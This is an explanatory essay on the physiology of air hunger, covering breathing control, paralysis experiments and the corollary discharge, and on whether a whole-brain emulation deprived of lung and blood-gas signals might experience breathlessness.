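# Air Hunger and Missing Body Signals in a Disembodied Brain

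## What a brain without a body would stop receiving

Air hunger is the uncomfortable urge to breathe that people feel late in a long breath-hold. It occurs when the brainstem, the stalk of tissue that joins the brain to the spinal cord, commands more breathing than the lungs deliver. Banzett, Lansing and Binks (2021), in *Air Hunger*, call it a primal sensation. It alerts a person to a failure of gas exchange, and the anxiety, frustration and fear that come with it push the person to act. It is the predominant form of breathlessness in most of the patient groups studied.

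A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain. Nobody has built one of a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes closed-loop models of a small worm and whole-brain models of the fruit fly, but only feasibility tests on supercomputers at human scale. A human emulation would contain a copy of the brainstem circuits that command breathing, but it would have no lungs, heart or blood unless its makers simulated them. Human physiology is relevant to whether it would feel air hunger, because physiologists have largely separated the signals that produce the feeling from those that relieve it.

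### The breathing loop

A feedback loop controls breathing. Dempsey and Welch (2023), in *Control of Breathing*, divide this loop into a rhythm generator in the brainstem, the sensory inputs that adjust the rhythm, and the motor outputs that carry it to the muscles.

The breathing rhythm starts in the pre-Bötzinger complex, a cluster of neurons in the lower brainstem. These neurons fire in a burst, which produces an inhalation, then go quiet for a short refractory period before the next burst. They need no input from the body or the higher brain, so a faithful copy of the circuit would presumably keep sending commands to breathe with nothing attached to it. The strength of these commands is called the respiratory drive, whether or not any muscle responds.

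In a living person the command reaches the diaphragm and the other breathing muscles, the chest expands and the lungs fill. The volume of one breath is the tidal volume; multiplied by the breathing rate, it gives minute ventilation. Some of that air reaches the alveoli, the small sacs where blood and air exchange gases, and carries off the carbon dioxide that the body makes. The level that remains in arterial blood follows from a short equation:

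alveolar ventilation (litres per minute) = 0.863 × carbon dioxide production (millilitres per minute) ÷ arterial carbon dioxide (mmHg)

A resting adult who produces 250 millilitres a minute needs 5.4 litres of alveolar ventilation to hold arterial carbon dioxide at the normal 40 mmHg. The curve is a hyperbola, so shortfalls become steadily more costly. By Dempsey and Welch's figures, a drop of 1.1 litres a minute raises carbon dioxide to 50 mmHg, and a further drop of only 0.7 litres takes it to 60. (Experimenters often measure end-tidal carbon dioxide, the pressure at the end of a breath out, as a stand-in for the arterial level.)

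Chemoreceptors, cells that sense carbon dioxide, acidity or oxygen, provide feedback on breathing. The central ones lie in the brainstem and the peripheral ones mainly in the carotid bodies of the neck. Dempsey and Welch describe them as error detectors. When carbon dioxide rises, they increase the drive to breathe, so ventilation increases and carbon dioxide falls again. The two groups interact. In experiments on awake dogs and goats, researchers supplied a carotid body with its own separate blood flow. Inhibiting the carotid body markedly reduced the brainstem's response to carbon dioxide, and stimulating it made the response steeper.

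Complete inhibition of the carotid bodies removes 25 to 35 percent of the resting drive to breathe. The source of the rest is still unclear. The central chemoreceptors are the usual candidate, but some animals with a weak or negligible response to added carbon dioxide maintain a normal carbon dioxide level when breathing ordinary air. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that an emulation could set the drive with one number.

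The brain also receives signals from the lungs. Pulmonary stretch receptors are nerve endings in the airways that fire as the lungs inflate. Their signals travel through the vagus nerve, the main nerve between the brainstem and the lungs, heart and gut. Nerve signals that travel from body to brain are called afferent signals. When researchers block the vagus nerve in animals or people, each breath in lasts longer, breathing slows and tidal volume grows, but the breathing rhythm continues. It is uncertain how much these signals govern ordinary human breathing, which is a separate question from how they affect the way breathing feels. *Dyspnea*, a chapter in a Virginia Tech physiology textbook, describes their effect on breathing as small in people compared with other species.

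### Air hunger, effort and tightness

Dyspnea is the medical term for all uncomfortable breathing. In *An Official American Thoracic Society Statement*, Parshall, Schwartzstein and colleagues (2012) separate it into at least three sensations with different mechanisms. They reject the view, which many doctors held for decades, that dyspnea is a single sensation, the sense of effort.

The sense of effort probably combines signals from the breathing muscles with awareness of the cortex's voluntary command to breathe. Joggers notice it, and it need not be unpleasant. Chest tightness accompanies airway narrowing in asthma and seems to come from receptors in the airways. There is fairly direct evidence that the two sensations are distinct. When a mechanical ventilator takes over the work of breathing for someone with asthma, the sense of excessive work can disappear while the tightness stays.

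When the brainstem sends a command to the breathing muscles, it also sends a copy, called a corollary discharge, up to the cortex. A person feels little air hunger if signals from the lungs and chest show that a matching breath has taken place, and more as the gap between the command and the breath grows. Air hunger does not require working muscles, since it occurs in people with high tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs from an injury high in the neck, often including the breathing muscles) and in healthy volunteers under neuromuscular block, a drug-induced paralysis of the voluntary muscles that leaves consciousness and sensation intact.

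*Dyspnea* points out that the first big breath after a long breath-hold brings great relief even though it does not return arterial carbon dioxide to normal. Stretch receptors in the lungs probably cause this relief. This is hard to confirm because researchers can study sensation almost only in humans and the vagal mechanisms almost only in other species, according to *Lung afferent activity*, a review of nerve signals from the lungs.

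Parshall and colleagues list sixteen possible sources of breathing sensation. Twelve lie outside the brain, including the stretch receptors, the carotid bodies, the sensors in the breathing muscles and the receptors in the skin of the face, and these are roughly what a disembodied brain would lose. The other four are the central chemoreceptors and three kinds of corollary discharge, from the brainstem, the motor cortex and the emotional circuits of the limbic system. A scan of the brain alone would therefore capture most of the machinery that generates the demand for air but none of the receptors that signal that the demand has been met. It would also miss the carotid bodies, which add to the demand, but this imbalance is still the reason to worry about air hunger in particular.

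### Why "no signal" is still an input

Breathing is one part of interoception, the brain's sensing of the body's interior. *Exploring the interplay of interoception in emotion, cognition, and mental health* (Ueno, Kimura and colleagues, 2025) also includes heartbeat, gut activity and autonomic changes, and notes that recent definitions add hormones and the immune system. The makers of an emulation have to decide what to do about each of these.

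They cannot avoid the decision by leaving the body out. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that set the terms for most later work, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) write the dynamics of such a system as x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where x(t) is the present state, f is the rule that turns one state into the next, and I is the inputs. Scanning and modelling a brain might in principle yield x and f, but not I, which came from the body, and no computer can evaluate f with I left blank. A programmer who writes no code for the lungs has in practice set their input to zero, or to whatever default the software uses.

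A zero also means different things on different nerves. No signal from the stretch receptors resembles lungs that are not filling. Researchers came close to silencing the carotid bodies in dogs and goats by using blood rich in oxygen and poor in carbon dioxide, and this lowered the drive to breathe. The central chemoreceptors respond to a chemical concentration rather than a train of nerve impulses, and no living brain has ever had zero carbon dioxide. If the modeller omits the chemistry, the cells will fire at whatever rate the fitted parameters produce, which is equivalent to setting an arbitrary carbon dioxide level.

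The brain might treat a missing signal as an emergency. According to Banzett, Lansing and Binks, the standard way to provoke air hunger in the laboratory is to raise the drive to breathe while mechanically restricting ventilation. An emulation with a high carbon dioxide setting and no signals from the lungs would reproduce that experiment, with no experimenter to stop it. The brain might instead ignore the missing signal. If the drive to breathe is low enough, there is no demand for the lungs to meet, and the absence of their signals may not matter.

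Or the brain might adapt. Dempsey and Welch report that in people and dogs that had lost both carotid bodies, the ventilatory response to carbon dioxide was much reduced within days, but the slower, central part of the response had returned to normal several months later. This adaptation restored sensitivity to carbon dioxide, which does not guarantee comfort. An emulation might well treat a missing signal as an emergency at first and adapt to it only after months of its own subjective time.

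### Does an emulation need a body?

The emulation literature has discussed bodies since the 2008 roadmap, but mostly with other concerns in mind. Sandberg and Bostrom propose three linked programs: a brain emulator, a simulator for the surroundings, and a virtual body between them, whose simulated organs and senses receive the emulation's motor commands and send signals back. They think an early emulation needs a body only as far as the brain requires one to keep working in the short term. They consider a body important over longer periods, because people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. That evidence concerns the outward senses and the limbs. The people in such studies were still breathing and their hearts were still beating, so the results provide little evidence about the loss of internal signals.

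The roadmap is firmer about body chemistry. Nutrients, hormones, salinity, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals all affect the brain, mostly below awareness until they produce something like hunger or thirst, and Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an emulation has to include some of this. They expect it to need little computation, because the body contains perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 relevant compounds and few change faster than once a second, which is slow compared with neural firing. They also say that relatively simple models already reproduce blood oxygenation accurately and might be enough to link exertion to brain state. Computing demands are therefore a weak reason to leave out blood gases, though a model that tracked only oxygen would still not supply a carbon dioxide value.

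For the present purpose, the roadmap seems weakest in its standard of success. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "convincing" virtual body, which feels nearly or wholly like the original, from an "adequate" one, which supplies enough of the right information for the emulation to function and act. They say early emulations need only an adequate body. But such a body could still leave its occupant feeling short of breath, since a person with severe breathlessness can often still talk, remember and solve problems.

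Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues set out the arguments for and against a faithful body. The first argument for one rests on the same deprivation findings. The second is that the brain and spinal cord tune motor skills to the limb lengths, mass and muscles of one particular body, so those skills might fail in a generic replacement. The third is that hormones and metabolites continually modulate mood, drives and experience, so capturing someone's ordinary temperament may require their ordinary internal environment.

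The opposing view is that identity resides in the brain, whose structure and dynamics hold memories and personality, while hormonal and similar influences are passing states. People remain themselves after losing limbs or organs, or after receiving an artificial cochlea or retina. The brain's orderly maps of the senses and muscles are also natural places to connect a substitute body. On this view, a substitute would be adequate if it provided a working feedback loop with the environment and the emulated brain could adapt to it.

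The brain-centred case is persuasive about identity, but it does not carry over to distress. Air hunger is the kind of passing state that the argument sets aside, and a person can suffer badly from it without becoming anyone else. The examples of replaced parts are also limited, because all of these patients kept a blood supply and some means of ventilating their lungs. No patient has lost every internal signal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues take neither side, but they hope that better simulation tools will let researchers settle the matter by experiment. Researchers who simulate animals already tend to include bodies. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that body simulation is central to recent virtual animals.

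This matters for welfare only if emulations can feel. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness outside their scope. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) observe that there is no agreement on the moral status of an uploaded person or on which capacities would confer it.

### The decisions

Linssen and Koene treat the choice of which bodily processes to model as a trade-off between fidelity and cost, and suggest in passing that some, such as the finite oxygenation of blood, may be undesirable to include. That is a sensible thought about oxygen supply, since an emulated neuron cannot starve. It does not dispose of the oxygen signal, because the carotid bodies' nerve fibres still need a firing rate. Someone who has to specify an emulation's internal signals faces at least these choices:

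- What carbon dioxide level the chemoreceptors should sense, and whether to hold it constant or let it move with the emulation's simulated breathing. A constant value breaks the loop, so that however hard the emulation tries to breathe, its blood gases stay where they were.
- Whether to supply signals of lung inflation, how large the simulated breaths should be, and whether they should follow the emulation's own drive or a fixed rhythm.
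- Which signals from the heart, gut and blood to add, and at what values.
- How far to rely on the brain to adapt to whatever is missing, when adaptation may take months and may restore a sensitivity that the makers would prefer to see fade.
- How to find out whether the result is distressing. Parshall and colleagues maintain that an adequate assessment of breathlessness depends on self-report, which requires an emulation that is able to answer. The test batteries that Linssen and Koene propose run from mazes and memory tasks to language and dexterity, and their purpose is to measure how closely an emulation resembles the original person. An emulation could score well on resemblance while in considerable discomfort, so its makers would have to ask about its breathing separately.

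## Can suffocation be felt without breathing?

Experiments in about 1990 showed that completely paralysed volunteers could still feel breathless. Until then, many physiologists believed that the feeling required muscle contraction. If that were true, an emulation without muscles could not suffer from breathlessness. However, the experiments involved only seven people, and two earlier volunteers had reported nearly the opposite.

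### The curare experiments

*Breath-holding and its breakpoint* (Parkes, 2005) describes how E. J. M. Campbell and colleagues paralysed two conscious volunteers in the late 1960s with d-tubocurarine, the active ingredient of the arrow poison curare. The experimenters ventilated the volunteers through a face mask with gas containing 63 percent oxygen. A tight cuff kept the drug out of one arm so that each volunteer could signal with that hand. The experimenters then switched the ventilator off and asked the volunteers to signal when they wanted it back on.

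According to Parkes, the volunteers lasted at least three times as long as in their ordinary breath-holds, though *Prior oxygenation, but not chemoreflex responsiveness, determines breath‐hold duration during voluntary apnea* (2021) gives a figure of two to three times. The experimenters intervened after about four minutes. End-tidal carbon dioxide reached as much as 72 mmHg, whereas an ordinary breath-hold in air, started with full lungs, typically ends at about 54 mmHg. When the volunteers could talk again, they reported no discomfort and no distressing feeling of suffocation.

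This fitted Campbell's own theory of breath-holding. Roughly, it held that the distress comes from a mismatch between the tension the breathing muscles develop and the movement that results. Paralysed muscles develop no tension, so there is no mismatch to feel.

Breath-hold time is a poor measure of sensation, however. Parkes notes that distraction can lengthen a breath-hold by 13 to 19 percent and practice by 37 percent, and suggests taking an effect seriously only if it nearly doubles the time. Campbell's result easily meets that standard. But it came from two people who knew what the experiment was about, and signaling for air involves a decision as well as a feeling.

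### Ventilated people with high tetraplegia

During a breath-hold, the lungs stop moving while carbon dioxide rises and oxygen falls. Banzett, Lansing and colleagues wanted to know what carbon dioxide does when a ventilator keeps the lungs moving. They began with ventilator-dependent people who had high tetraplegia, and reported in 1989 that these people felt air hunger when their carbon dioxide was raised.

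These patients were a good test of the muscle theory because a high enough spinal cord injury paralyses virtually all the muscles of inhalation and exhalation, as Brown, DiMarco and colleagues (2006) explain in *Respiratory Dysfunction and Management in Spinal Cord Injury*. This happens when the injury is above the third to fifth segments of the neck, where the phrenic nerves, which drive the diaphragm, leave the spinal cord.

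Later work supported the 1989 finding. In *Self-Control and External Control of Mechanical Ventilation Give Equal Air Hunger Relief*, Bloch-Salisbury and colleagues (1998) studied people whose spinal cords carried no signals past the first or second segment. With ventilation constant at about 10 litres a minute, raising carbon dioxide above the resting level produced moderate air hunger, which larger breaths relieved. *Air hunger* reproduces their data.

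People with tetraplegia may feel air hunger less strongly than able-bodied people do. Brown and colleagues cite evidence that a steady high level of carbon dioxide makes them less breathless. This is hard to interpret, because a high spinal injury cuts off sensation from the chest wall as well as commands to it, and people who have lived on a ventilator for years have had time to adapt.

The evidence from tetraplegia also did not rule out the muscle theory, because a person with a high spinal injury may still have some use of the neck muscles. A defender of the theory could attribute the air hunger to whatever contraction remained. The next step was to paralyse every muscle in people with healthy nervous systems.

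### Complete paralysis

In *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990) paralyzed four healthy, unsedated volunteers with vecuronium, a neuromuscular blocker. A ventilator supplied oxygen-rich gas at a fixed rate and tidal volume. The experimenters varied the carbon dioxide in the gas without the volunteers' knowledge, and the volunteers rated their air hunger every 45 seconds.

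While paralysed, the four subjects felt little or no air hunger at a median end-tidal carbon dioxide of 35 mmHg, but all reported severe air hunger at a median of 44 mmHg. Before the paralysis, they had reported the same degree of air hunger at essentially the same levels. Afterwards, all four agreed that "air hunger", "urge to breathe" and "shortness of breath" could describe the sensation, and said it was like holding one's breath. They noticed no fundamental difference between the feeling before and during paralysis.

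This experiment is persuasive because the volunteers did not know the gas level. A volunteer who expected paralysis to be unpleasant might have given high ratings throughout, and one who expected to feel nothing might have given low ones, but neither expectation would make the ratings rise and fall with the gas level. The two levels were also close together, one slightly below the normal 40 mmHg and the other slightly above it.

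*Air hunger* notes that an independent laboratory repeated the experiment because it had overturned a long-held belief. In *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*, Gandevia, Killian and colleagues (1993) paralysed three fully conscious volunteers with atracurium, a similar drug. They confirmed that the block was complete by applying strong electrical stimulation to the nerves to the diaphragm and to a foot muscle, which produced no electrical response in either muscle.

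They raised carbon dioxide in three ways, and recorded the mean end-tidal level at which the volunteers rated their breathlessness as severe:

- 46 mmHg when the volunteers rebreathed their own exhaled gas, so that carbon dioxide gradually built up.
- 52 mmHg when the experimenters also added carbon dioxide to the circuit at 250 millilitres a minute.
- 42 mmHg during "breath-holding", which for a paralysed person means that the ventilator has stopped.

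None of these values differed significantly from those measured just before paralysis. Paralysis also did not lengthen the breath-holds, which averaged 79 seconds before paralysis and 78 seconds during it, according to Parkes.

The spread from 42 to 52 mmHg is a reason not to treat any of these numbers as a fixed threshold. The extra carbon dioxide roughly matched what a resting body makes, so it would have made the level rise faster. Air hunger lags behind changes in carbon dioxide, so the level had probably risen further by the time the feeling caught up, which would explain the 52. During the breath-holds the lungs were still, so the volunteers lacked the relief that comes with each inflation, which may be why a lower level was enough to cause air hunger.

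### How a paralysed person gives a rating

Like Campbell, Gandevia and colleagues used an arm cuff to keep one hand usable during paralysis. The volunteers could move its fingers for only the first 20 to 30 minutes because the cuff also cut off the arm's blood supply. Without that hand, they would have had no voluntary way to report severe breathlessness. An emulation with disconnected outputs would also be unable to report it voluntarily.

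*Air hunger* compares one run from each laboratory, but the laboratories used different rating terms and scales. The volunteer in Gandevia's laboratory rated "respiratory discomfort" on a scale whose midpoint meant "severe", while the one in Banzett's laboratory rated "air hunger" on a scale whose midpoint meant "slight plus". Combining the scores as if they measured the same thing would therefore be wrong. "Respiratory discomfort" is also the broader term and could include a sore throat from the breathing tube. Still, both volunteers later chose "urge to breathe" to describe what they had felt.

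Both volunteers were authors on the papers that reported their results. This is a smaller problem for Banzett's experiment, where the gas changes were secret, than for Gandevia's, where anyone rebreathing exhaled gas or lying next to a stopped ventilator could guess whether their carbon dioxide was rising or falling.

Gandevia and colleagues also found that commands to other muscles still had effects when the muscles could not respond. When the paralysed volunteers tried to grip with a hand, their heart rate rose by 7 to 15 beats a minute and their mean blood pressure by 20 to 32 mmHg, about as much as when they had really gripped. Magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex through the skull gave them the illusion of twitches in the wrist and fingers. So brain activity can produce a bodily feeling without any movement, and not only in breathing. The next section covers the evidence that a copy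 of the breathing command does this for air hunger.

### Why did Campbell's volunteers feel no distress?

Nobody has settled whether suffocation can be felt without breathing. Parkes calls the studies by Campbell and Gandevia "probably irreconcilable and unrepeatable", and is more sympathetic to Campbell than most later writers are.

Parkes's main suggestion is that Gandevia's volunteers were more uncomfortable because they had a tube passed through the nose into the windpipe. Campbell's volunteers wore a face mask, although one also had an airway device in the mouth. Gandevia's volunteers also ended their breath-holds at a mean carbon dioxide level of only 43 mmHg, both with and without paralysis. If the tube made them stop, paralysis could have removed some other source of distress without lengthening the breath-hold. This is a reasonable objection to the breath-hold times, but it does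 not explain why breathlessness rose steadily with carbon dioxide during rebreathing, when the same tube was in place throughout.

Paralysis also lowers the body's metabolic rate, which slows the rise in carbon dioxide. This should lengthen a breath-hold a little, but is very unlikely to triple it.

Other experiments suggest that Campbell's finding about breath-holding was real. Noble and colleagues injected local anaesthetic into both phrenic nerves of three volunteers, which paralysed the diaphragm and left most other muscles working. Breath-holds became about twice as long, and all three volunteers said the sensation was weaker or different. Late in a breath-hold, the diaphragm starts to contract rhythmically and involuntarily. These contractions are plausibly unpleasant, and paralysis would remove that part of the discomfort.

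On this reading, the breathing muscles contribute to the discomfort of holding one's breath, but air hunger can occur without them. That would explain why paralysis sometimes makes a breath-hold easier. It would not fully explain why Campbell's volunteers reported no discomfort even at 72 mmHg, when Banzett's reported severe discomfort at 44 mmHg.

The muscle theory held that contraction was essential, but seven people felt air hunger or severe breathlessness without it. That contradicts the theory even though two other people did not have these sensations. The small numbers matter much more for other questions, such as how many people would react this way and at what carbon dioxide level.

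Parkes raises the possibility that nerve endings in the diaphragm, which respond to chemical changes in the muscle, could keep sending signals while the muscle is paralysed. Banzett and colleagues had ruled out contraction as the source of air hunger, but not these nerve endings. This matters for an emulation because it would have no diaphragm to send such signals.

Patients with tetraplegia from an injury at the first or second segment of the spinal cord still felt air hunger, even though signals from the phrenic nerves enter the cord below the injury and could not have reached the brain. The two kinds of experiment complement each other, because the drug removes any leftover contraction and the injury blocks the phrenic signals. However, Parkes thinks the vagus nerve may also carry signals from the diaphragm, and these could still reach the brain because the vagus bypasses the spinal cord.

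### Distress from the paralysis itself

Being awake and unable to move can be frightening whatever the carbon dioxide level. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, an article in an anaesthesia newsletter, describes several volunteer studies. In 2015 Schuller and colleagues paralysed ten anaesthesia providers, again sparing one forearm so they could answer questions. The volunteers understood the drugs and had agreed to take them, but anxiety was still common, and one said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die".

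Partial paralysis can be distressing too. In 1989 Pavlin, Holle and Schoene gave a curare drug to six volunteers, including themselves. The volunteers became anxious as their airways partly closed and they had trouble swallowing. More recently, Snoek and colleagues gave volunteers enough rocuronium, another paralysing drug, to cause symptoms such as double vision. Six of these volunteers withdrew because of panic or discomfort.

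This fear probably affected how the volunteers in the 1990 experiment felt overall, but it cannot explain the pattern of their air hunger ratings. They were just as paralysed at 35 mmHg, where they reported little or no air hunger, as at 44 mmHg. Fear might have amplified the air hunger at the higher level, but if it had done so strongly, the ratings would probably have been higher during paralysis than before it, and they were about the same.

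For an emulation, the fear is a separate problem from air hunger. Schuller's volunteers described paralysis with rocuronium as "indistinguishable from lying comfortably at rest", which suggests that a lack of muscle activity need not feel bad. They could still feel their skin and the bed beneath them, so their reports are weak evidence about losing all sensation. Some of the fear seems to come from understanding one's situation. The same article quotes a physician who was accidentally awake and paralysed during an operation, and was terrified when she realised she would feel the surgery. An emulation that found it could not move might panic even if its breathing signals were comfortable.

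### What carries over to a brain without a body

Air hunger does not require working muscles, and this is the finding that carries over best to emulations. If an emulation can feel anything, leaving out the diaphragm and chest muscles will not protect it from air hunger. Adding simulated muscles would not help either, unless their activity also changed the signals from the lungs or the blood.

The volunteers' comfort at 35 mmHg applies less well to an emulation. Every paralysed volunteer had a beating heart, circulating blood and an intact vagus nerve, and a ventilator filled their lungs during most of the tests. In the two runs that *Air hunger* compares, the ventilator delivered 0.92 litres 12.5 times a minute in Banzett's laboratory (about 11.5 litres a minute) and 1 litre 8.8 times a minute in Gandevia's (about 8.8 litres a minute). Each breath produced a large inflation signal, which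 may be part of why the volunteers were comfortable at 35 mmHg. An emulation with the same carbon dioxide setting but no lung signals would be in a condition these experiments did not test.

These experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of low oxygen. All three laboratories kept oxygen high, so the air hunger came from carbon dioxide, with little contribution from the carotid bodies' response to low oxygen. An emulation whose carotid inputs signalled low oxygen might feel worse at the same carbon dioxide level.

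Parkes describes an experiment that counts against assuming that a brain with fewer signals from the body must be more distressed. Guz, Noble and colleagues anaesthetised the vagus and glossopharyngeal nerves on both sides in three volunteers, which blocked signals from both the lungs and the carotid bodies. The volunteers could then hold their breath roughly three times as long, and with less distress. Noble's group thought that the vagus carries a signal that builds up the diaphragm's contractions during a breath-hold, and that these contractions cause distress because they cannot draw in air. This cannot fully explain air hunger, because Banzett's volunteers felt it when their diaphragms could not contract.

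A paralysed person whose ventilator had been stopped was the closest these studies came to a brain without lungs. Even then, the lungs held some air, and their stretch receptors could still send a steady signal. The evidence also conflicts most for this condition. Campbell's two volunteers reported no distress with carbon dioxide as high as 72 mmHg, while Gandevia's three reported severe distress at a mean of 42 mmHg. It is more cautious to plan for Gandevia's result. If it holds, an emulation with motionless lungs might be very close to severe air hunger even at a normal carbon dioxide setting.

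## How unmatched drive becomes air hunger

The paralysis experiments showed that air hunger does not require muscle contraction, but they did not identify which signal in the brain produces it. The cortex might sense chemoreceptor activity directly. It might instead sense the corollary discharge, a copy of the brainstem's command to breathe. Or some part of the brain might compare that command with the signals returning from the lungs.

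If air hunger follows chemoreceptor activity, an emulation's makers could monitor the simulated blood gases and little else. If it follows the brainstem's command to breathe, they would have to record the brainstem's output, which can rise while carbon dioxide stays the same.

### Chemoreceptors or the command to breathe?

Extra carbon dioxide excites the chemoreceptors and raises the drive at the same time, so adding it cannot separate the two explanations. Lane, Adams and Guz (1990), in *The Effects of Hypoxia and Hypercapnia on Perceived Breathlessness During Exercise*, avoided this problem by using exercise, which increases ventilation with little change in blood gases. Eighteen volunteers pedalled an exercise bicycle on separate days. In one test they worked hard while breathing ordinary air. In two others they did lighter work while the experimenters secretly added carbon dioxide or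 reduced the oxygen so that ventilation matched the hard test. End-tidal carbon dioxide averaged about 43 mmHg in the hard test but rose to 56 mmHg in the carbon dioxide test.

The volunteers rated their breathlessness about the same with added carbon dioxide, and lower when oxygen was reduced. This counts against the idea that people sense their chemoreceptors directly, since the added carbon dioxide should then have felt worse. However, the volunteers could breathe as much as they liked, so their drive was largely satisfied. A few also described the carbon dioxide test with phrases like "couldn't get enough air in", which suggests that a single rating scale may have missed a difference in how the breathlessness felt.

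Fixed ventilation gives a better test. *Hypoxic and hypercapnic drives to breathe generate equivalent levels of air hunger* (Moosavi, Golestanian and colleagues, 2003) compared low oxygen with high carbon dioxide and found that they produced equal air hunger when they caused the same drive to breathe. *Air hunger* reports that when experimenters abruptly lowered oxygen and kept ventilation constant, air hunger followed the same two-phase course that ventilation follows in people breathing freely.

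*Physiology of nitrogen*, a review, argues instead that the carotid bodies have a special role in breathlessness. It notes that people can hold their breath much longer after surgical removal of their carotid bodies, and that oxygen-rich gas, which nearly silences the carotid bodies, reduces or abolishes breathlessness. But removing or silencing them also lowers the drive, so both explanations predict these results. The review also says that low oxygen causes more breathlessness than other stimuli at any given level of ventilation, which conflicts with the ratings that Lane and colleagues collected. The carotid bodies probably matter mainly through their effect on drive.

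### Separating air hunger from effort

The brainstem commands breathing automatically, and the motor cortex can command it voluntarily. In *Acute partial paralysis alters perceptions of air, hunger, work and effort*, Moosavi, Topulos and colleagues (2000) tested which command matters for air hunger by weakening the breathing muscles. Their volunteers breathed a little over 30 litres a minute, either driven by a carbon dioxide level of 49 mmHg or on purpose with carbon dioxide at 41 mmHg. A short-acting paralysing drug then reduced their vital capacity, the largest breath they could manage, by 39 percent. Ventilation did not change, so the weakened muscles must have been receiving stronger commands.

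On a seven-point scale, the median ratings of effort and work rose by 3 to 3.5 points in both conditions. Air hunger rose by 2.5 points when carbon dioxide drove the breathing. *Air hunger* reports that the rating stayed at zero throughout the voluntary breathing condition.

Direct sensing does not easily explain these results, because air hunger rose while carbon dioxide and ventilation stayed the same. The results fit the idea that air hunger comes from the brainstem's command and effort from the motor cortex's. But the researchers did not record from the brainstem and inferred the stronger command from the unchanged ventilation. The weakened volunteers said they were also breathing voluntarily in the carbon dioxide condition, so some of the extra command came from the cortex, and it is unclear how much the brainstem contributed.

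If the interpretation is right, activity in an emulation's motor cortex would be a poor guide to its air hunger. An emulation straining to move a missing chest might feel effort, which is usually much easier to bear than air hunger. *Air hunger* describes an experiment in which healthy volunteers endured the strongest air hunger they could tolerate and, separately, breathed against a resistance until they could no longer keep up. The air hunger provoked a much stronger emotional response than the maximal breathing work.

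### The path upwards from the brainstem

If corollary discharge causes air hunger, neurons must carry it from the brainstem towards the cortex. *Ascending projection from the respiratory centre to mesencephalon and diencephalon* (Vibert, Caille and colleagues, 1979) reports that cats under local anaesthesia had neurons above the breathing centres whose firing increased in time with the phrenic nerve. The cats' breathing rhythm was independent of lung and chest movement, so the neurons could not simply have been responding to that movement.

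In 1992, Chen and colleagues recorded from the thalamus, a relay between the brainstem and the cortex. *Air hunger* reproduces one of their recordings, from a paralysed cat whose cortex they had removed. After they stopped the ventilator, carbon dioxide and phrenic nerve activity rose. About midway through the recording, the drive seemed to reach a threshold, and the thalamic neuron began to fire faster and faster. Human air hunger follows a similar course when a person starts a breath-hold with low carbon dioxide.

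In the same year, Eldridge and Chen recorded from a neuron in the midbrain, the uppermost part of the brainstem, in paralysed cats without a working forebrain. While the vagus nerves were intact, the neuron fired only when the ventilator was paused. After the researchers cut both nerves, it fired whether or not the ventilator was running. Cooling the nerves suggested that the silencing signal came from slowly adapting pulmonary stretch receptors, which keep firing while the lungs stay inflated.

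A cat with cut vagus nerves is a fairly close analogue of an emulation without simulated lungs. The cat's lungs were moving, but its brain received no vagal signal of the movement, and the neuron stayed active. If that neuron carries the signal for air hunger, even perfect ventilation of the blood would not switch the signal off. But its role is far from certain, because a cat without a working forebrain cannot show what it feels, and the activity could serve arousal or a reflex.

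The route in people is less certain. According to *Respiration-Driven Brain Oscillations in Emotional Cognition*, the neurons that generate the breathing rhythm do not project directly to the neocortex. The review names the thalamus and the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus involved in arousal, as possible relays, but describes the anatomy of the proposed corollary discharge as still unknown. Clinicians have also tried stimulating the thalamus electrically to relieve breathlessness.

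The lung signals have a better-known entry point, the nucleus of the solitary tract in the lower brainstem. *The integrated brain network that controls respiration* describes neurons there called P-cells, whose firing rate follows lung volume. In an emulation, these cells would be a good place to check whether signals from a simulated breath are reaching the brain.

### Subtraction or mismatch?

Lung signals might relieve air hunger in two ways, which accounts of breathlessness often fail to distinguish. *Rethinking dyspnea in pulmonary rehabilitation* (Lagravinese, Castellana and colleagues, 2026) describes breathlessness as the result of drive that feedback does not match, and also says that lung inflation can weaken the sensation. These descriptions lead to nearly the same predictions in a person with normal lungs, but to different predictions when there are no lungs.

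In the subtraction model, drive produces the sensation and lung signals inhibit it:

air hunger = sensation produced by drive − relief produced by lung inflation

The result cannot fall below zero, and the drive has to pass a threshold before it produces any sensation. *Air hunger* favours a pathway of this kind, but says that nobody knows whether the lungs' inhibition acts in the brainstem, the cortex or both.

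In the mismatch model, the brain uses the command to predict a breath and responds to the difference between the predicted and actual breath:

air hunger = inflation expected from the command − inflation signalled by the lungs

On this view, drive is unpleasant only when it is unmatched. *Neural mechanisms of respiratory interoception* (2024) proposes a "respiratory neural comparator" that combines many kinds of afferent signal. Müller, Kerl and Dellweg (2025), in *The Neuroanatomical Correlates of Dyspnea*, connect this idea to predictive coding, a theory in which the brain continually predicts its inputs and registers the errors. In their account, the brain can also revise its predictions to fit the feedback.

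Both equations are simplifications, since neither model has an agreed formula. They make the following predictions for a brain without lung signals:

| Model | Low drive, no lungs | High drive, no lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Little or no air hunger, because the drive is below the threshold | Severe air hunger for as long as the drive stays high |
| Mismatch | Some air hunger, because even weak commands go unanswered | Severe air hunger at first, which might fade if the brain stops expecting breaths |

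The important disagreement is about low drive. If the subtraction model is right, the makers of an emulation could prevent air hunger by keeping the drive low, perhaps without simulating lungs. If the mismatch model is right, they would have to supply breaths, stop the breathing rhythm, or wait for the brain to adapt.

The thalamic recording slightly favours subtraction. The large rise in thalamic firing came only after a delay, even though the cat's phrenic activity was already increasing and no breaths were arriving. A mismatch model could explain the delay if the brain ignores small errors, but its predictions would then be much closer to those of the subtraction model.

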